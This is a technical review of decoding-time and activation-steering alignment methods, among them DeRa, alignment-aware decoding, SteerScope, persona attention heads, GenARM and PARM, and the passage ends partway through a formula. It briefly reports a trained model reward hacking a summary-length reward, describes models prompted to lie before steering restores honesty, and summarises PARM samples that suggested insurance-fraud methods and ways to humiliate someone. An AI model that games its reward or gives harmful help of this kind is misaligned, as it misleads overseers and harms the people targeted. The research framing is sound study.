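BlendIn therefore protects against uncertain guides better than against confidently wrong ones. A guide that assigns a probability of 0.9 to a wrong token gets a weight of at least 0.75 against a base model with a confidence of 0.3, which is enough for the wrong token to be chosen. Gan and colleagues call the weighting "quality-aware", but the formula measures confidence and agreement, which are only indirect signs of quality.

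They reported relative gains over Nudging of up to 50% on samples of 100 questions, but some of the scores were very low. The 50% gain was a rise from 10% to 15% on XSTest when Llama guided Gemma. When Qwen guided Llama, the score on the same benchmark rose from 3% to 4%, which is a 33% gain but only one more prompt. The same pair improved from 27% to 31% on GSM8K and from 48% to 50% on TruthfulQA.

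The gains nearly disappeared on the full test sets. None of the three pairs tested improved on GSM8K. The largest gain was from 52% to 54% on XSTest, with a margin of error of about six points on each score. BlendIn made no difference on any of the three benchmarks when Llama guided Gemma, a pair for which Nudging already worked well.

Some of the numbers also conflict. When Llama guided Gemma, Nudging scored 10% on XSTest in the small sample but 90% on the full set, a gap far too large for random sampling to explain. For Qwen guiding Llama, the paper gives BlendIn's full-set accuracy on GSM8K at default settings as 29% in one place and 12% in another. In the test that gave 12%, a fixed weight of 0.5 reached 28%, so it is unclear whether the formula is better than a constant weight.

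Rejecting doubtful suggestions outright didn't work well either. Gan and colleagues tried accepting the guide's token only if the base model also ranked it highly and the guide was more confident than the base model. When a small Gemma model guided a larger one on GSM8K, this filter lowered accuracy from 66% to 41%.

Where a method blends may matter more than how it sets the weights. Fei and colleagues averaged the base model's and guide's probabilities at every token and got 48.0% average accuracy with Llama-2, compared with 58.0% for Nudging on the same questions. Their version differs considerably from BlendIn because it used only each model's five most probable tokens, while BlendIn blends up to 100 and acts only where the base model is uncertain. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* also intervenes only at uncertain positions, but it reweights the base model's tokens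 with a value model instead of taking tokens from a guide. *Trust Your Guide Only When Certain* (2026) is a more recent attempt to account for uncertainty.

### Mixing a model with its own earlier version

A guide from the same model avoids mismatched vocabularies. Developers usually train a chatbot first on example answers and then on human preferences, which leaves them with a version from before the preference training and one from after it. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, combine the logits of these two versions in a method called DeRa:

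P(next token) = softmax( λ · z_after + (1 − λ) · z_before )

This gives the earlier version at λ = 0 and the later one at λ = 1. Values in between weaken the effect of preference training, and values above 1 exaggerate it.

The formula follows from the target distribution in the first section. If preference training with a KL penalty of strength β works perfectly, the ratio of a response's probability after training to its probability before is proportional to e^(r/β). Raising this ratio to the power λ makes it proportional to e^(λr/β), as training with a penalty of β/λ would. Developers can therefore try many penalties without retraining. This equivalence is exact for complete responses, but DeRa applies the formula one token at a time, so its results are approximate.

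Large values of λ magnify small differences between the versions. Suppose training raises one token's probability from 0.1 to 0.3 and lowers another's from 0.6 to 0.5. At λ = 2, the first token is about twice as likely as the second. At λ = 10, it is about 60,000 times as likely, so the model almost never picks the second token, even where the sentence needs it.

In one experiment, a model had to turn a list of arguments about student debt into prose without adding any of its own. At λ = 0.011, it invented extra arguments. At λ = 2, it kept to the list and wrote naturally. At λ = 5, it became less fluent, copying the arguments word for word and inserting stray characters.

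DeRa can also reproduce reward hacking that comes from training. Liu and colleagues rewarded a small model for writing summaries of a certain length. As λ increased, more summaries had the right length, but a larger language model judged them worse. Models retrained with correspondingly weaker penalties showed the same decline, so the reward caused it.

In a more realistic summarisation task, DeRa's win rates generally matched those of retrained models, even for λ above 1. But the gap between DeRa and the retrained models widened as λ grew on a second measure, how often each model gave higher probability to the summary people preferred. DeRa is therefore a less reliable guide to how a retrained model would behave when λ is high.

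DeRa doubles the time and memory needed for generation because it runs two models. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) avoids this by training a single model to imitate the mixture of the two, but this loses the advantage of not changing the weights.

### Keeping only plausible tokens

As λ grows, DeRa depends less on how probable a token is and more on how much training changed its probability. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* takes this to the limit. Its method, AAD, uses models trained with DPO and selects the token with the largest ratio:

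P_after(token) / P_before(token)

Without a restriction, this rule typically produces degenerate text. Suppose training raises the probability of "the" from 0.50 to 0.52, "small" from 0.05 to 0.10, and a stray symbol from 0.000001 to 0.00001. The ratios are 1.04, 2 and 10, so the rule picks the symbol. The rule often passes over words that hold a sentence together because both versions of the model already give them high probabilities. The ratios for rare tokens are also unreliable, since preference datasets are small and may hardly include them.

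AAD therefore chooses only among tokens whose probability after training is at least 10% of the top token's. In the example, the minimum is 0.052, which excludes the symbol, so AAD picks "small". DExperts limited its candidates in a similar way. In tests on three datasets, AAD's reward peaked when the minimum was between about 10% and 20% of the top probability.

In a study using a three-billion-parameter Llama model, 40 raters preferred AAD to greedy decoding from the DPO model in 58.7% of comparisons and to best-of-2 in 73.5%. The study's 502 judgements were split across the baselines, so the smaller lead is fairly uncertain.

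After Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model tested, was trained on the Nectar dataset, automatic judges disagreed about whether AAD improved its outputs. A reward model trained on the same dataset rated AAD above greedy decoding 84% of the time, but GPT-4 did so only 44% of the time. AAD may have amplified preferences specific to Nectar that GPT-4's ratings didn't reflect. With the larger Llama models, GPT-4 rated AAD higher in 76% of comparisons, so the disagreement doesn't extend to every model.

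The method's performance also depends on how developers trained the later version. With models trained by PPO, AAD improved on the baselines for two datasets but did much worse on a third. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* suggests that PPO doesn't preserve the probability differences that the method relies on.

Even with the plausibility filter, AAD's reward fell rapidly as beam search used more beams to look for high ratios. A wider search could improve the reward when AAD applied the ratio only where the model's entropy was high and used the later version's ordinary probabilities elsewhere.

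## Adding vectors to a model's internal activations

Nudging and DeRa run a second model alongside the first. Activation steering instead adds a precomputed vector to the model's activations during generation, which takes almost no extra time. PPLM also changed a model's activations, but it had to compute a new change for every token.

The main alternative to activation steering is prompting. Anyone can ask a chatbot to be funnier or to mention bridges, so a steering vector is worth using only if it does something a written request can't, or achieves the same effect with less loss of quality.

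### Building and adding a steering vector

As a model processes a token, each layer adds its output to a running list of numbers called the residual stream. The simplest way to find a vector for a concept is to run the model on texts that contain the concept and texts that don't, record the residual stream at one layer, and subtract one average from the other:

v = (mean activation with the concept) − (mean activation without it)

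During generation, the program changes the activation h at that layer to:

h′ = h + α · v

α is the guidance strength, and a negative value suppresses the concept. Suppose each activation had only two numbers, and the average activation was (3, 1) with the concept and (1, 2) without it. The vector is the difference, (2, −1), and steering an activation of (1, 2) at α = 0.5 changes it to (2, 1.5).

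*Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) built such vectors for six personas, including "humorous" and "evil". Each persona had five pairs of system prompts (standing instructions to a chatbot), with one prompt in each pair asking for the trait and the other for neutral behaviour. The model answered 20 questions under each prompt, which gave 200 responses per persona to average.

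The subtraction removes what the two groups of responses have in common but keeps every difference between them, including unintended ones. If the humorous answers are also more informal, the vector will make the model more informal as well as funnier. Using more examples reduces chance differences but not a consistent one like this.

### Why large vectors damage text

A model's later layers have learned to process the range of activations that ordinary text produces. According to *A Coin Flip Per Token*, an added vector can push activations outside this range and make the output incoherent or repetitive.

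A large steering vector can overwhelm the information about the text, because models typically rescale the residual stream to a standard length before each layer processes it. Suppose the steering vector has the same length as the original activation, is at right angles to it, and is added with strength α. After rescaling, the original activation keeps 1/√(1 + α²) of its size, which is 71% at α = 1, 32% at α = 3 and 10% at α = 10. At α = 10, the next layer receives almost the same input for every token, which may be one reason why over-steered models repeat themselves.

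In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) tested steering strengths from 1 to 20 on Llama 3.1 8B across 50 behaviours. Expression of the intended trait rose at first, usually peaked at a low or moderate strength, and then fell. Coherence and relevance fell throughout and approached zero at the highest strengths. ARGS showed the same over-steering when its reward weight was too large. A few behaviours, mostly formatting habits, benefited from stronger steering.

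### SteerScope's comparison with prompting

AxBench, a benchmark that Wu and colleagues released in 2025, compared activation steering with prompting and fine-tuning on 500 concepts. Simple prompting did better than steering. Some newer steering methods have scored higher than prompting on AxBench, but the benchmark measures side effects only on relevance and fluency.

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) introduced SteerScope in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* to test whether this lead remains when the comparison covers more side effects. They tested 23 methods on the two-billion and nine-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. Nineteen of the methods steer activations, two use prompts and two change the model's weights. For each of up to 500 concepts, another model wrote 72 pairs of responses. Both responses in a pair answered the same instruction, but only one included the concept. Most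 of the methods learned from these pairs.

GPT-4o-mini then rated steered responses to everyday instructions. It gave each response a score of 0, 1 or 2 for how clearly it expressed the concept, how relevant it was to the instruction and how fluent it was. Following AxBench, Yang and colleagues combined the scores with a harmonic mean:

overall = 3 / (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

The harmonic mean of scores of 2, 2 and 1 is 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1), or 1.5. If any score is zero, the overall score is defined as zero. A response that expresses the concept clearly and fluently but ignores the instruction therefore scores zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 1.33.

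They used the overall score to choose a strength for each method. For the main comparison, they plotted concept expression against the average loss on eleven other measures, including relevance, fluency, knowledge, mathematics, social bias, resistance to attacks and refusals of harmless requests.

Any activation steering method that made the model express concepts more strongly than prompting did also caused more side effects. A-PSR, one of the best steering methods, raised the nine-billion-parameter model's concept score by 1.30, but the eleven side-effect measures worsened by an average of 12% of their ranges.

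The average depends on how much each measure counts, so Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a million random sets of weights. In more than 99.8% of these sets, no other method beat prompting on both concept expression and side effects. When a few measures had most of the weight, this share fell to 89% for the smaller model and 92% for the larger one. A user who cares about only one or two side effects may therefore find a steering method that beats prompting.

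The table shows some results for the smaller model on 50 text concepts. Each number is the change from the unsteered model on the 0–2 scale. DiffMean is the difference between averages described above, while the other four steering methods learn their interventions through training.

| Method | Concept gain, English | Relevance loss, English | Fluency loss, English | Relevance loss, other languages | Fluency loss, other languages |
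|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.05 |
| LoReFT | 1.21 | 0.42 | 0.04 | 0.57 | 0.10 |
| RePS | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.17 | 0.82 | 0.43 |
| HyperSteer | 0.79 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| DiffMean | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.61 | 0.58 |

DiffMean produced about a third of prompting's concept gain and lost far more fluency. The choice of layer may have hurt its results. Yang and colleagues applied all single-layer methods at layer 20, about three quarters of the way through the smaller model and halfway through the larger one. DiffMean did better on the larger model, with a concept gain of 0.46 and a fluency loss of 0.14, but prompting still did much better, with a gain of 1.08 and a loss of 0.04.

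Small differences in these scores may not mean much, because the judge agrees only moderately with human raters. AxBench compared the same judge with five raters and found a correlation of 0.58. The raters agreed with one another about as well, at 0.57, so the judge was no worse than a person.

### Larger losses in other languages

Yang and colleagues also tested the methods on Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish versions of the instructions, using the strengths they had chosen in English. On the smaller model, 13 methods had a large enough effect in English to allow a comparison. Relevance fell further in the other languages than in English for 11 of these methods, and fluency fell further for 9.

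With most methods, the concept came through about as strongly in other languages as in English. DiffMean's concept gain was 0.31 in both cases, but its fluency loss rose from 0.26 in English to 0.58 in the other languages. A developer who tested only whether the vector still produced the concept in Korean would miss the increased fluency loss.

The larger model was less sensitive. DiffMean's fluency loss rose only from 0.14 to 0.20, and A-PSR's fell from 0.10 to 0.05. But A-PSR's answers lost more relevance in the other languages on both models, so its steady fluency doesn't mean it answered foreign-language questions equally well.

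### Personality traits and public figures

SteerScope mostly tests whether a model can include a given subject in its answers. Bas and Novak tested a wider range of behaviours, from double spacing to imitating Marie Curie, and compared steering to prompts such as "You are [persona description]".

Steered responses averaged 49.3 out of 100 for coherence, compared with about 88 for prompting. They averaged 44.0 for relevance, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for the two prompted models. Steered models often stopped addressing the question and showed only the behaviour the vector promoted.

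These averages probably overstate the damage from a well-tuned vector. They cover "all trials", and the paper doesn't state which strengths those trials used. If they included the highest strengths, where coherence approached zero, the averages mix sensible settings with ones no developer would use. SteerScope's comparison is fairer in this respect because it uses each method's best strength.

The results also varied by behaviour. Steering scored slightly higher than prompting the same Llama model on personality traits (90.8 vs. 87.9) and on misaligned behaviours such as deception (71.3 vs. 69.4). It scored much lower on personas such as pirates (67.1 vs. 88.7) and on public figures (51.4 vs. 89.1).

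Bas and Novak suggest that a vector can shift a general tendency but can't supply knowledge. Imitating Marie Curie well requires facts about her life and work, which a prompt can lead the model to recall. This explanation fits their results, but they steered only at layer 15, and another layer might work better for public figures.

They also tested whether the distance between positive and negative examples could predict which vectors would work, but its correlation with trait expression across the 50 behaviours was only −0.045. For a vegan persona, vectors built from more examples could be applied at higher strengths before quality collapsed, perhaps because averaging had removed more of the chance differences.

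### Coherence that collapses without warning

Izawa and colleagues found that the standard tests of knowledge and fluency developers often use to check a steering vector can miss serious damage. They steered Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B toward and away from their six personas and had GPT-4.1-mini rate the coherence of the responses from 0 to 100.

Steering toward a persona damaged coherence sooner and more sharply than steering away from it. According to Izawa and colleagues, this is because steering a chatbot toward evil or helplessness moves it away from how it usually writes, whereas steering it toward neutral behaviour moves it closer.

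Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, stayed within 0.5% of the unsteered score for every persona except "hallucination", even at steering strengths where the model's prose had become incoherent. One likely reason is that a multiple-choice answer can be a single letter, so small errors can't build up as they do over a long response.

Perplexity was also unreliable. On Qwen, it rose about equally in both steering directions, although coherence fell much more in one. On Llama, it roughly followed the loss of coherence. Scores on IFEval, which checks whether responses follow explicit instructions, fell modestly, but coherence collapsed at lower steering strengths.

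The judge's coherence rating covered clarity and the absence of made-up information as well as fluency, so a model steered to hallucinate loses points for doing so. This doesn't explain why the same pattern appeared for humour and passion.

### Unintended changes in readable text

A vector can also cause a preference mismatch by changing behaviours that nobody meant to change, while the text remains readable. For example, a user may ask for more initiative and also get longer explanations.

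In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They defined 67 behaviours, such as concision, thoroughness and refusal, and built a vector for each. They tested the vectors on Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B, and kept the 47 to 52 per model that reliably changed the behaviour they were built for.

For each vector, they found the range of strengths that didn't produce degenerate text. They then generated responses to 96 prompts at five strengths in this range, and a separate model rated every response from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours. The slope of a line through these ratings measures how much a behaviour changes as steering gets stronger.

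Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs showed a statistically significant side effect, or about 22 to 33 per vector. The median side effect changed a rating by 0.20 to 0.25 points from one end of the usable range to the other. Random vectors changed ratings by only about 0.007 points, so disturbing the model in an arbitrary direction doesn't explain the effects.

Some of these effects are unsurprising because the behaviours overlap. For example, a more concise model will almost inevitably explain less. Ong and colleagues found that a single pattern, a trade-off between elaborate and terse answers, accounted for about 64% of the variation in effects. But roughly half of the significant effects hardly changed when they removed this pattern, so overlap between behaviours can't explain all of them.

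Many effects also depended on which of two behaviors was steered. On Gemma-3-4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more often, but steering toward admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviors with significant effects in both directions, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs.

The angle between two vectors is a poor predictor of whether they will interfere, though developers commonly use it as a safety check and assume that nearly perpendicular vectors won't. The angle is the same whichever vector comes first, so it can't predict when A affects B differently than B affects A. Angles explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best adjusted measure explained 23%.

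Ong and colleagues instead estimated how a vector's influence would spread through later layers, using only unsteered text. For the larger side effects, their method correctly predicted whether a behaviour would increase or decrease in 68% to 78% of cases. Developers could use these predictions to decide which side effects to test first, but the predictions are wrong too often to replace the tests.

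### Control over strength

The best argument for activation steering is that developers can adjust its strength in small steps, which is hard to do with a prompt. SteerScope's two prompting methods show how unpredictable the effects of wording can be. One used instructions that a language model wrote for each concept, and the other used a fixed sentence telling the model to include the concept even if the answer made no sense.

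The fixed sentence had a weaker effect than the other wording on the smaller Gemma model (a concept gain of 0.77 compared with 0.96) but a stronger effect on the larger one (1.45 compared with 1.08). A developer who wanted slightly more or less of a concept would have had to test both wordings to know which to use.

On the larger model, the fixed sentence produced a slightly higher concept gain than steering with A-PSR at its chosen strength (1.45 vs. 1.41), but it also reduced relevance more (by 0.51 vs. 0.20).

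At low strengths, steering sometimes improved abilities it wasn't meant to affect, as Yang and colleagues saw in the smaller model's MMLU scores. When they reversed the vectors, the gains disappeared or turned into losses, which suggests that the gains came from the particular concept rather than from slightly disturbing the model. Such gains depend on a chance match between concept and task, so developers can't rely on them.

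### Trained interventions

DiffMean builds its vector from whatever differences exist between two groups of texts. Other methods keep the model's weights frozen and train the vector, or a slightly more complex change to the activations, based on how it affects the model's output. In SteerScope, trained methods generally had better trade-offs than untrained ones, probably because training penalises changes that produce the wrong text.

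A-PSR combines a trained vector with a gate that sets its strength separately for each token. It steers every layer, while a related method, S-PSR, steers only one. On the smaller Gemma model, A-PSR had a larger concept gain than S-PSR (1.31 versus 0.78) and a smaller fluency loss (0.07 versus 0.38). Both differences were smaller on the larger model.

A-PSR also learns from prompts. Its developers designed it to imitate a prompt's effect on the model's activations, and Yang and colleagues trained it with the same instructions they used for prompting. Its good results are therefore evidence for training and gating, but they don't show that a developer can do without a well-written prompt.

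Training a vector also requires examples, whereas a prompt needs none. With only 24 examples per concept, A-PSR raised the smaller model's overall score by 0.63 and DiffMean raised it by 0.03, compared with 0.79 for prompting. A-PSR came closer to its best performance when it had more examples.

### Steering fewer tokens

A gate can also skip tokens that don't need steering. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) tested this with Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B. They told each model in a system prompt to lie or be dismissive, then used steering to restore honesty or compassion.

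Their methods measure how far each token's activation lies along the honesty direction. A classifier trained on honest and dishonest responses sets a threshold, m, and the program steers only tokens below it. The first method, StTP, moves every such token to a fixed target. The second, StMP, moves a token from position ρ to:

ρ + 2α (m − ρ)

At α = 1, this reflects the token to the same distance on the other side of the threshold. The example in the table uses a threshold of 2 and a target of 5 for StTP, and compares both methods with ordinary steering that adds 4 to every token.

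| Position before steering | Ordinary steering | StTP | StMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 1.9 | 5.9 | 5 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 7 | 3 | 3 |

Ordinary steering pushes the token at 3 further along even though it is already honest. StTP leaves that token alone but makes a large change to the token at 1.9, which was almost honest enough, whereas StMP barely moves that second token.

All three methods restored much of the missing honesty and compassion. Ordinary steering lowered scores on all three tests of general ability, even at its chosen settings, while StMP preserved them best. StTP also preserved them, except when it steered Llama toward honesty. Herbster and colleagues explain that StTP moves many of Llama's neutral tokens a long way because they fall below or near the honesty threshold.

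In conversations of five or ten turns, the model repeated its own sentences and phrases most with ordinary steering and least with StMP. In the conversations about compassion, coherence also declined over ten turns with ordinary steering, but not with the other two methods.

The coherence scores for single responses, generally between 87 and 95 out of 100 at the best layers, are less informative than the ability tests and the longer conversations. Herbster and colleagues chose only settings that kept at least 90% of the coherence the model had under an honest or compassionate prompt, so the chosen settings had to score high. They did not use the ability tests or the longer conversations to make that choice.

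Herbster and colleagues dispute the finding that prompting beats steering. They attribute much of the gap to poor training data for the vectors and to steering at the wrong layer. The second criticism may apply to SteerScope, which steers at a fixed layer. But the two experiments also test steering under different conditions. In SteerScope, nothing stops the model from following a prompt. Herbster and colleagues start with a prompt that tells the model to misbehave, so a user's request for honesty would conflict with it. Steering could therefore work better than prompting in their experiment, even if prompting is the better way to add a subject to an ordinary answer.

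*A Coin Flip Per Token* uses a simpler approach, steering tokens chosen at random. On Llama-3.1-8B, steering half the tokens kept more than 95% of the reduction in toxicity. Emotions needed more frequent steering, and steering 70% of tokens kept over three quarters of the effect. Steering fewer tokens also did less damage to fluency. However, the best strength per token rose as the number of steered tokens fell, so part of this benefit may disappear once a developer retunes the strength.

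### Preserving the length of activations

Spherical Steering rotates the activation toward the concept while keeping its length fixed. This should help if large vectors do damage by making activations too long, but it hardly worked in SteerScope. On the smaller Gemma model, it raised the concept score by only 0.08 and lowered fluency by 0.23. On the larger one, the changes were 0.03 and 0.07.

Keeping an activation vector's length fixed doesn't guarantee fluent text, because rotating the vector can still produce a direction that rarely occurs in the model. *A Coin Flip Per Token* also preserves length, but adds a limit on activations and a penalty for repetition. It applies all three to every steering method it tests, so its main comparisons can't show how much any one of them helps.

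### Steering three attention heads

Izawa and colleagues suspected that the problem came from intervening in the residual stream. The stream carries information about facts, grammar and everything else the model is processing, so a vector built from it picks up much that is unrelated to the persona. They looked for the parts of the model where the persona first appears.

The direction of the persona vectors changed sharply at one attention layer, then stayed stable in later layers. An attention layer contains many heads, each of which gathers information from earlier tokens in its own way. At the layer where the direction changed, the same three heads contributed most to the persona vector for all six personas, though the three heads differed between Qwen and Llama.

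To check that these heads mattered, Izawa and colleagues switched off the main persona heads in Qwen, starting with this layer, while prompting the model to adopt the persona. The persona faded, but coherence and MMLU scores stayed stable. Switching off random heads didn't have this effect.

They then compared steering these three heads with steering the residual stream and other sites. They measured the average trait score each method could reach while keeping coherence at 80 or above. For humour in Qwen, this score was 60.7 for the three heads and at most 29.6 for the residual stream. Across six personas, each strengthened and suppressed, the three heads did best in 11 of 12 cases for Qwen and 9 of 12 for Llama.

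The three exceptions for Llama all involved strengthening a harmful trait. For hallucination, steering the residual stream after the attention layer scored 56.3, while steering the heads scored 38.5. When Izawa and colleagues strengthened harmful traits, residual-stream steering also sometimes lowered MMLU and IFEval scores less than steering the heads did. They conclude that harmful behaviour involves more of the model than style does.

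The method may also be harder to apply to other models. In Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, the heads that shape personas were spread over several layers, so a developer would have to search and steer more layers.

### Separate drafts for separate values

*VISPA* (Zheng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses steering to represent conflicting values, such as tradition and self-direction, in answers to moral questions. Adding several vectors at once makes a model unstable, so the system picks six relevant values and writes a separate steered draft for each. A probe, a small classifier that reads activations, sets the steering strength for each question so that the vector is no larger than necessary. Another model then combines the drafts.

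VISPA was tested by steering Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, with seven different models as the final writer. On health questions, the metric was the share of relevant values that the final answer covered. VISPA covered more than Ethos, a method that prompts a model to play different personas, with five of the seven writers. With Llama-2-7B as the writer, VISPA covered 35.9% and Ethos covered 23.1%. Ethos did better with both Qwen models. With the smaller one, Ethos covered 44.3% and VISPA covered 36.5%.

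Coverage doesn't measure how well the steered drafts are written. An unsteered model writes the final answer and can repair awkward sentences from the drafts before the user sees them, so a good final answer isn't evidence that steering left the drafts undamaged.

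## Combining objectives by user-stated weights

VISPA handled conflicting values by writing a separate draft for each. A decoder could instead balance them in a single response, using weights the user states, such as 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for harmlessness. Researchers call this list of weights a preference vector. The weights can't be negative and add up to one.

Retraining a model for every preference vector becomes impractical as the number of objectives grows. If weights vary in steps of 0.1, there are 11 possible vectors for two objectives, 66 for three and 1,001 for five. Steering during generation needs only one reward model per objective, or a single one that covers them all, and the user can change the weights at any time. The difficulty is making the output reflect those weights.

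### How GenARM applies the weights

Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, use an autoregressive reward model, which is a language model whose log-probability for a response serves as the reward:

r(x, y) = log P(y₁ | x) + log P(y₂ | x, y₁) + log P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) + …

Here x is the prompt, and y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the response. Each term is the reward for one token, which avoids the trouble ARGS has with unfinished text. Like ordinary reward models, this one learns from pairs of responses. After training on harmlessness data, one such model gave high rewards to "respect" and "kind" and low ones to "ignore" and "cruel".

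Xu and colleagues proved that requiring the reward to be a log-probability doesn't limit the target distributions that a reward model can represent, even though probabilities must add up to one. Any reward becomes a log-probability once you subtract a suitable constant for the prompt, which changes the reward of every response to that prompt by the same amount.

For two objectives, GenARM gives each candidate token v the following score and applies softmax to the results:

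score(v) = log p(v) + (1/β) · [ α₁ log P₁(v) + α₂ log P₂(v) ]

Here p is the base model's probability, and P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities from the reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. All three depend on the prompt and the text so far. The user's weights, α₁ and α₂, add up to one, so they set only the balance between the objectives, and β sets the overall guidance strength. As with DeRa, applying the formula one token at a time makes the result approximate.

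### Why equal weights may not give equal influence

Suppose the base model assigns two tokens equal probability. The helpfulness model gives the first token a log-probability 4 units higher than the second's, while the harmlessness model gives it one 1 unit lower. With equal weights and β = 1, the first token's score is higher by 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 1 = 1.5, which makes it about 4.5 times as likely as the second.

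A user who changes the weights to 0.3 for helpfulness and 0.7 for harmlessness still gets the first token about 1.6 times as often as the second. The two tokens are equally likely only at weights of 0.2 and 0.8, where each objective contributes 0.8.

This isn't necessarily a mistake. A gap of 4 might mean the first token is much more helpful and the second only slightly safer, in which case most people would want the first. But the gap may also be an accident of training. Each reward model learns only which of two responses is better on its own objective, so nothing makes one unit of helpfulness comparable to one unit of harmlessness. Gap size depends on how consistent the labels are, how long training lasts, and a scaling constant the developer chooses. Users who see only the weights can't tell which explanation applies.

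### PARM's comparison with GenARM and MOD

In *PARM*, Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) argue that GenARM's outputs fail to match the stated weights because its reward models are trained separately, so their rewards can conflict when the decoder adds them. Their method, PARM, trains a single reward model for all the objectives.

PARM was compared with GenARM and MOD. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced MOD, which mixes the next-token predictions of several language models, each fine-tuned for one objective. With equal weights on three objectives, MOD's overall reward was 12.8% higher than that from merging the models' parameters.

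The main experiment used Alpaca-7B as the base model and PKU-SafeRLHF-10K, a dataset that labels which of two answers is more helpful and which is less harmful. Lin and colleagues trained on 8,000 examples and tested on 1,500, using 11 weight settings from (0, 1) to (1, 0). Two existing reward models scored the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, so each method has two average rewards at each setting.

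They summarised these results with two measures. One is hypervolume, the size of the region of reward combinations, bounded below by a fixed reference point, that a method's results equal or exceed. With two objectives, it is an area. Suppose a method earns rewards of (4, 1) at one setting and (1, 4) at another, and the reference point is (0, 0). Each result covers a rectangle with an area of 4, and the rectangles overlap by 1, so the hypervolume is 7. Adding a result of (3, 3) would raise it to 11. Larger values mean the method offers better or more varied trade-offs.

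The mean inner product multiplies each reward by the user's weight for it, adds the results, and averages the totals over all the weight settings.

The table includes two further experiments, both using a version of MOD in which small fine-tuned models guide a frozen larger one. In one, the 7B models guided Alpaca-65B. In the other, models with 1.1 billion parameters guided LLaMA-2-7B-Chat toward helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, at 36 weight settings.

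| Method | Hypervolume, 7B | Mean inner product, 7B | Hypervolume, 65B | Mean inner product, 65B | Hypervolume, three objectives | Mean inner product, three objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOD | 89.96 | 2.15 | 96.57 | 2.94 | 42.92 | 0.92 |
| GenARM | 99.34 | 0.80 | 114.76 | 1.81 | 44.38 | 0.93 |
| PARM | 113.38 | 2.59 | 121.73 | 3.46 | 82.12 | 1.42 |

PARM did best on both measures in all three experiments. With two objectives, GenARM beat MOD on hypervolume but had a much lower mean inner product. This can happen because hypervolume doesn't depend on which weights produced which result. In the example above, suppose the method scores (4, 1) when the weights are (0.9, 0.1) and (1, 4) when they are (0.1, 0.9). The mean inner product is then 3.7. If the method swapped the two results, giving the safer answers to users who asked for helpfulness, the hypervolume would still be 7,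 but the mean inner product would fall to 1.3.

GenARM's scores fit a milder version of this problem, in which good trade-offs are available but users don't get them by stating the corresponding weights. Lin and colleagues also found that GenARM's results clustered and left gaps, so some changes to the weights had little effect while others had a large one.

### What a higher mean inner product means

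A higher mean inner product doesn't always indicate a closer match to the balance the user wanted. At weights of (0.7, 0.3), rewards of (4, 0) score 2.8 and rewards of (2, 1) score only 1.7, even though (2, 1) roughly matches the ratio of the weights and (4, 0) gives harmlessness a reward of 0.

Which result is better depends on what the weights mean. If a request for "70% helpful and 30% harmless" sets an exchange rate, as it does in GenARM's formula, one point of helpfulness is worth about 2.3 points of harmlessness, and the user should be glad to give up one point of harmlessness for two of helpfulness. But the user may mean that the answer should contain some of each, and may not realise that the decoder could trade all of one away.

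A method can also score well on this measure without following the weights. Suppose one method gets rewards of (4, 0), (2, 2) and (0, 4) at weights of (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1). It follows the weights closely, and its mean inner product is 3.33. Another method ignores the weights and gets (3.5, 3.5) every time, so its mean is higher, at 3.5. Adding one point to every reward would also raise the measure by one without changing how well the outputs follow the weights.

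These experiments used reward models to score the answers, rather than asking people to state weights and then judge the answers themselves. The reward models came from the research group that built the training dataset, so they may share some of the dataset's biases. Neither hypervolume nor mean inner product measures fluency.

The published sample answers give some idea of how the weights affect PARM's output. When a user asked how to get away with insurance fraud, PARM suggested several methods if all the weight was on helpfulness and refused if it was all on harmlessness. With equal weights, it advised the user to make accurate claims and consult a lawyer. But when a user asked about embarrassing someone in public, lowering the weight on helpfulness from 1.0 to 0.6 hardly changed the answer, which still listed ways to humiliate the person. At 0.3, PARM advised against it but still listed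 a few ways to do it.

### Joint training

PARM's reward model takes the weights as an input. Each training step draws a random preference vector and adjusts the reward model to it. It then calculates the loss on examples for each objective, multiplies each loss by that objective's weight, and updates the model to reduce the total.

A short calculation shows why this might make the weights more meaningful. Suppose answer A is more helpful than answer B, but B is less harmful. Let d be the reward model's scaled score for A minus its score for B. The loss for this pair is:

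−α₁ log σ(d) − α₂ log σ(−d)

The loss is lowest when σ(d) = α₁, where d is the reward for A minus the reward for B. At equal weights, the best value of d is 0, so the reward model learns to favour neither answer. At (0.7, 0.3), it is about 0.85 in favour of A. The weights therefore directly set the size of the preference. In GenARM, each reward model is trained on only one of the two labels, and nothing keeps the reward gaps in proportion.

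The drawback of this approach is that the labels record which answer is better but not by how much. At equal weights, joint training would treat a slightly more helpful but very dangerous answer as equal to a safe one. A large gap in GenARM can be an accident of training, but it can also carry useful information.

Retraining the whole reward model for each preference vector would defeat the purpose, so PARM uses a small adapter:

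θ(α) = θ₀ + s · B · W(α) · A

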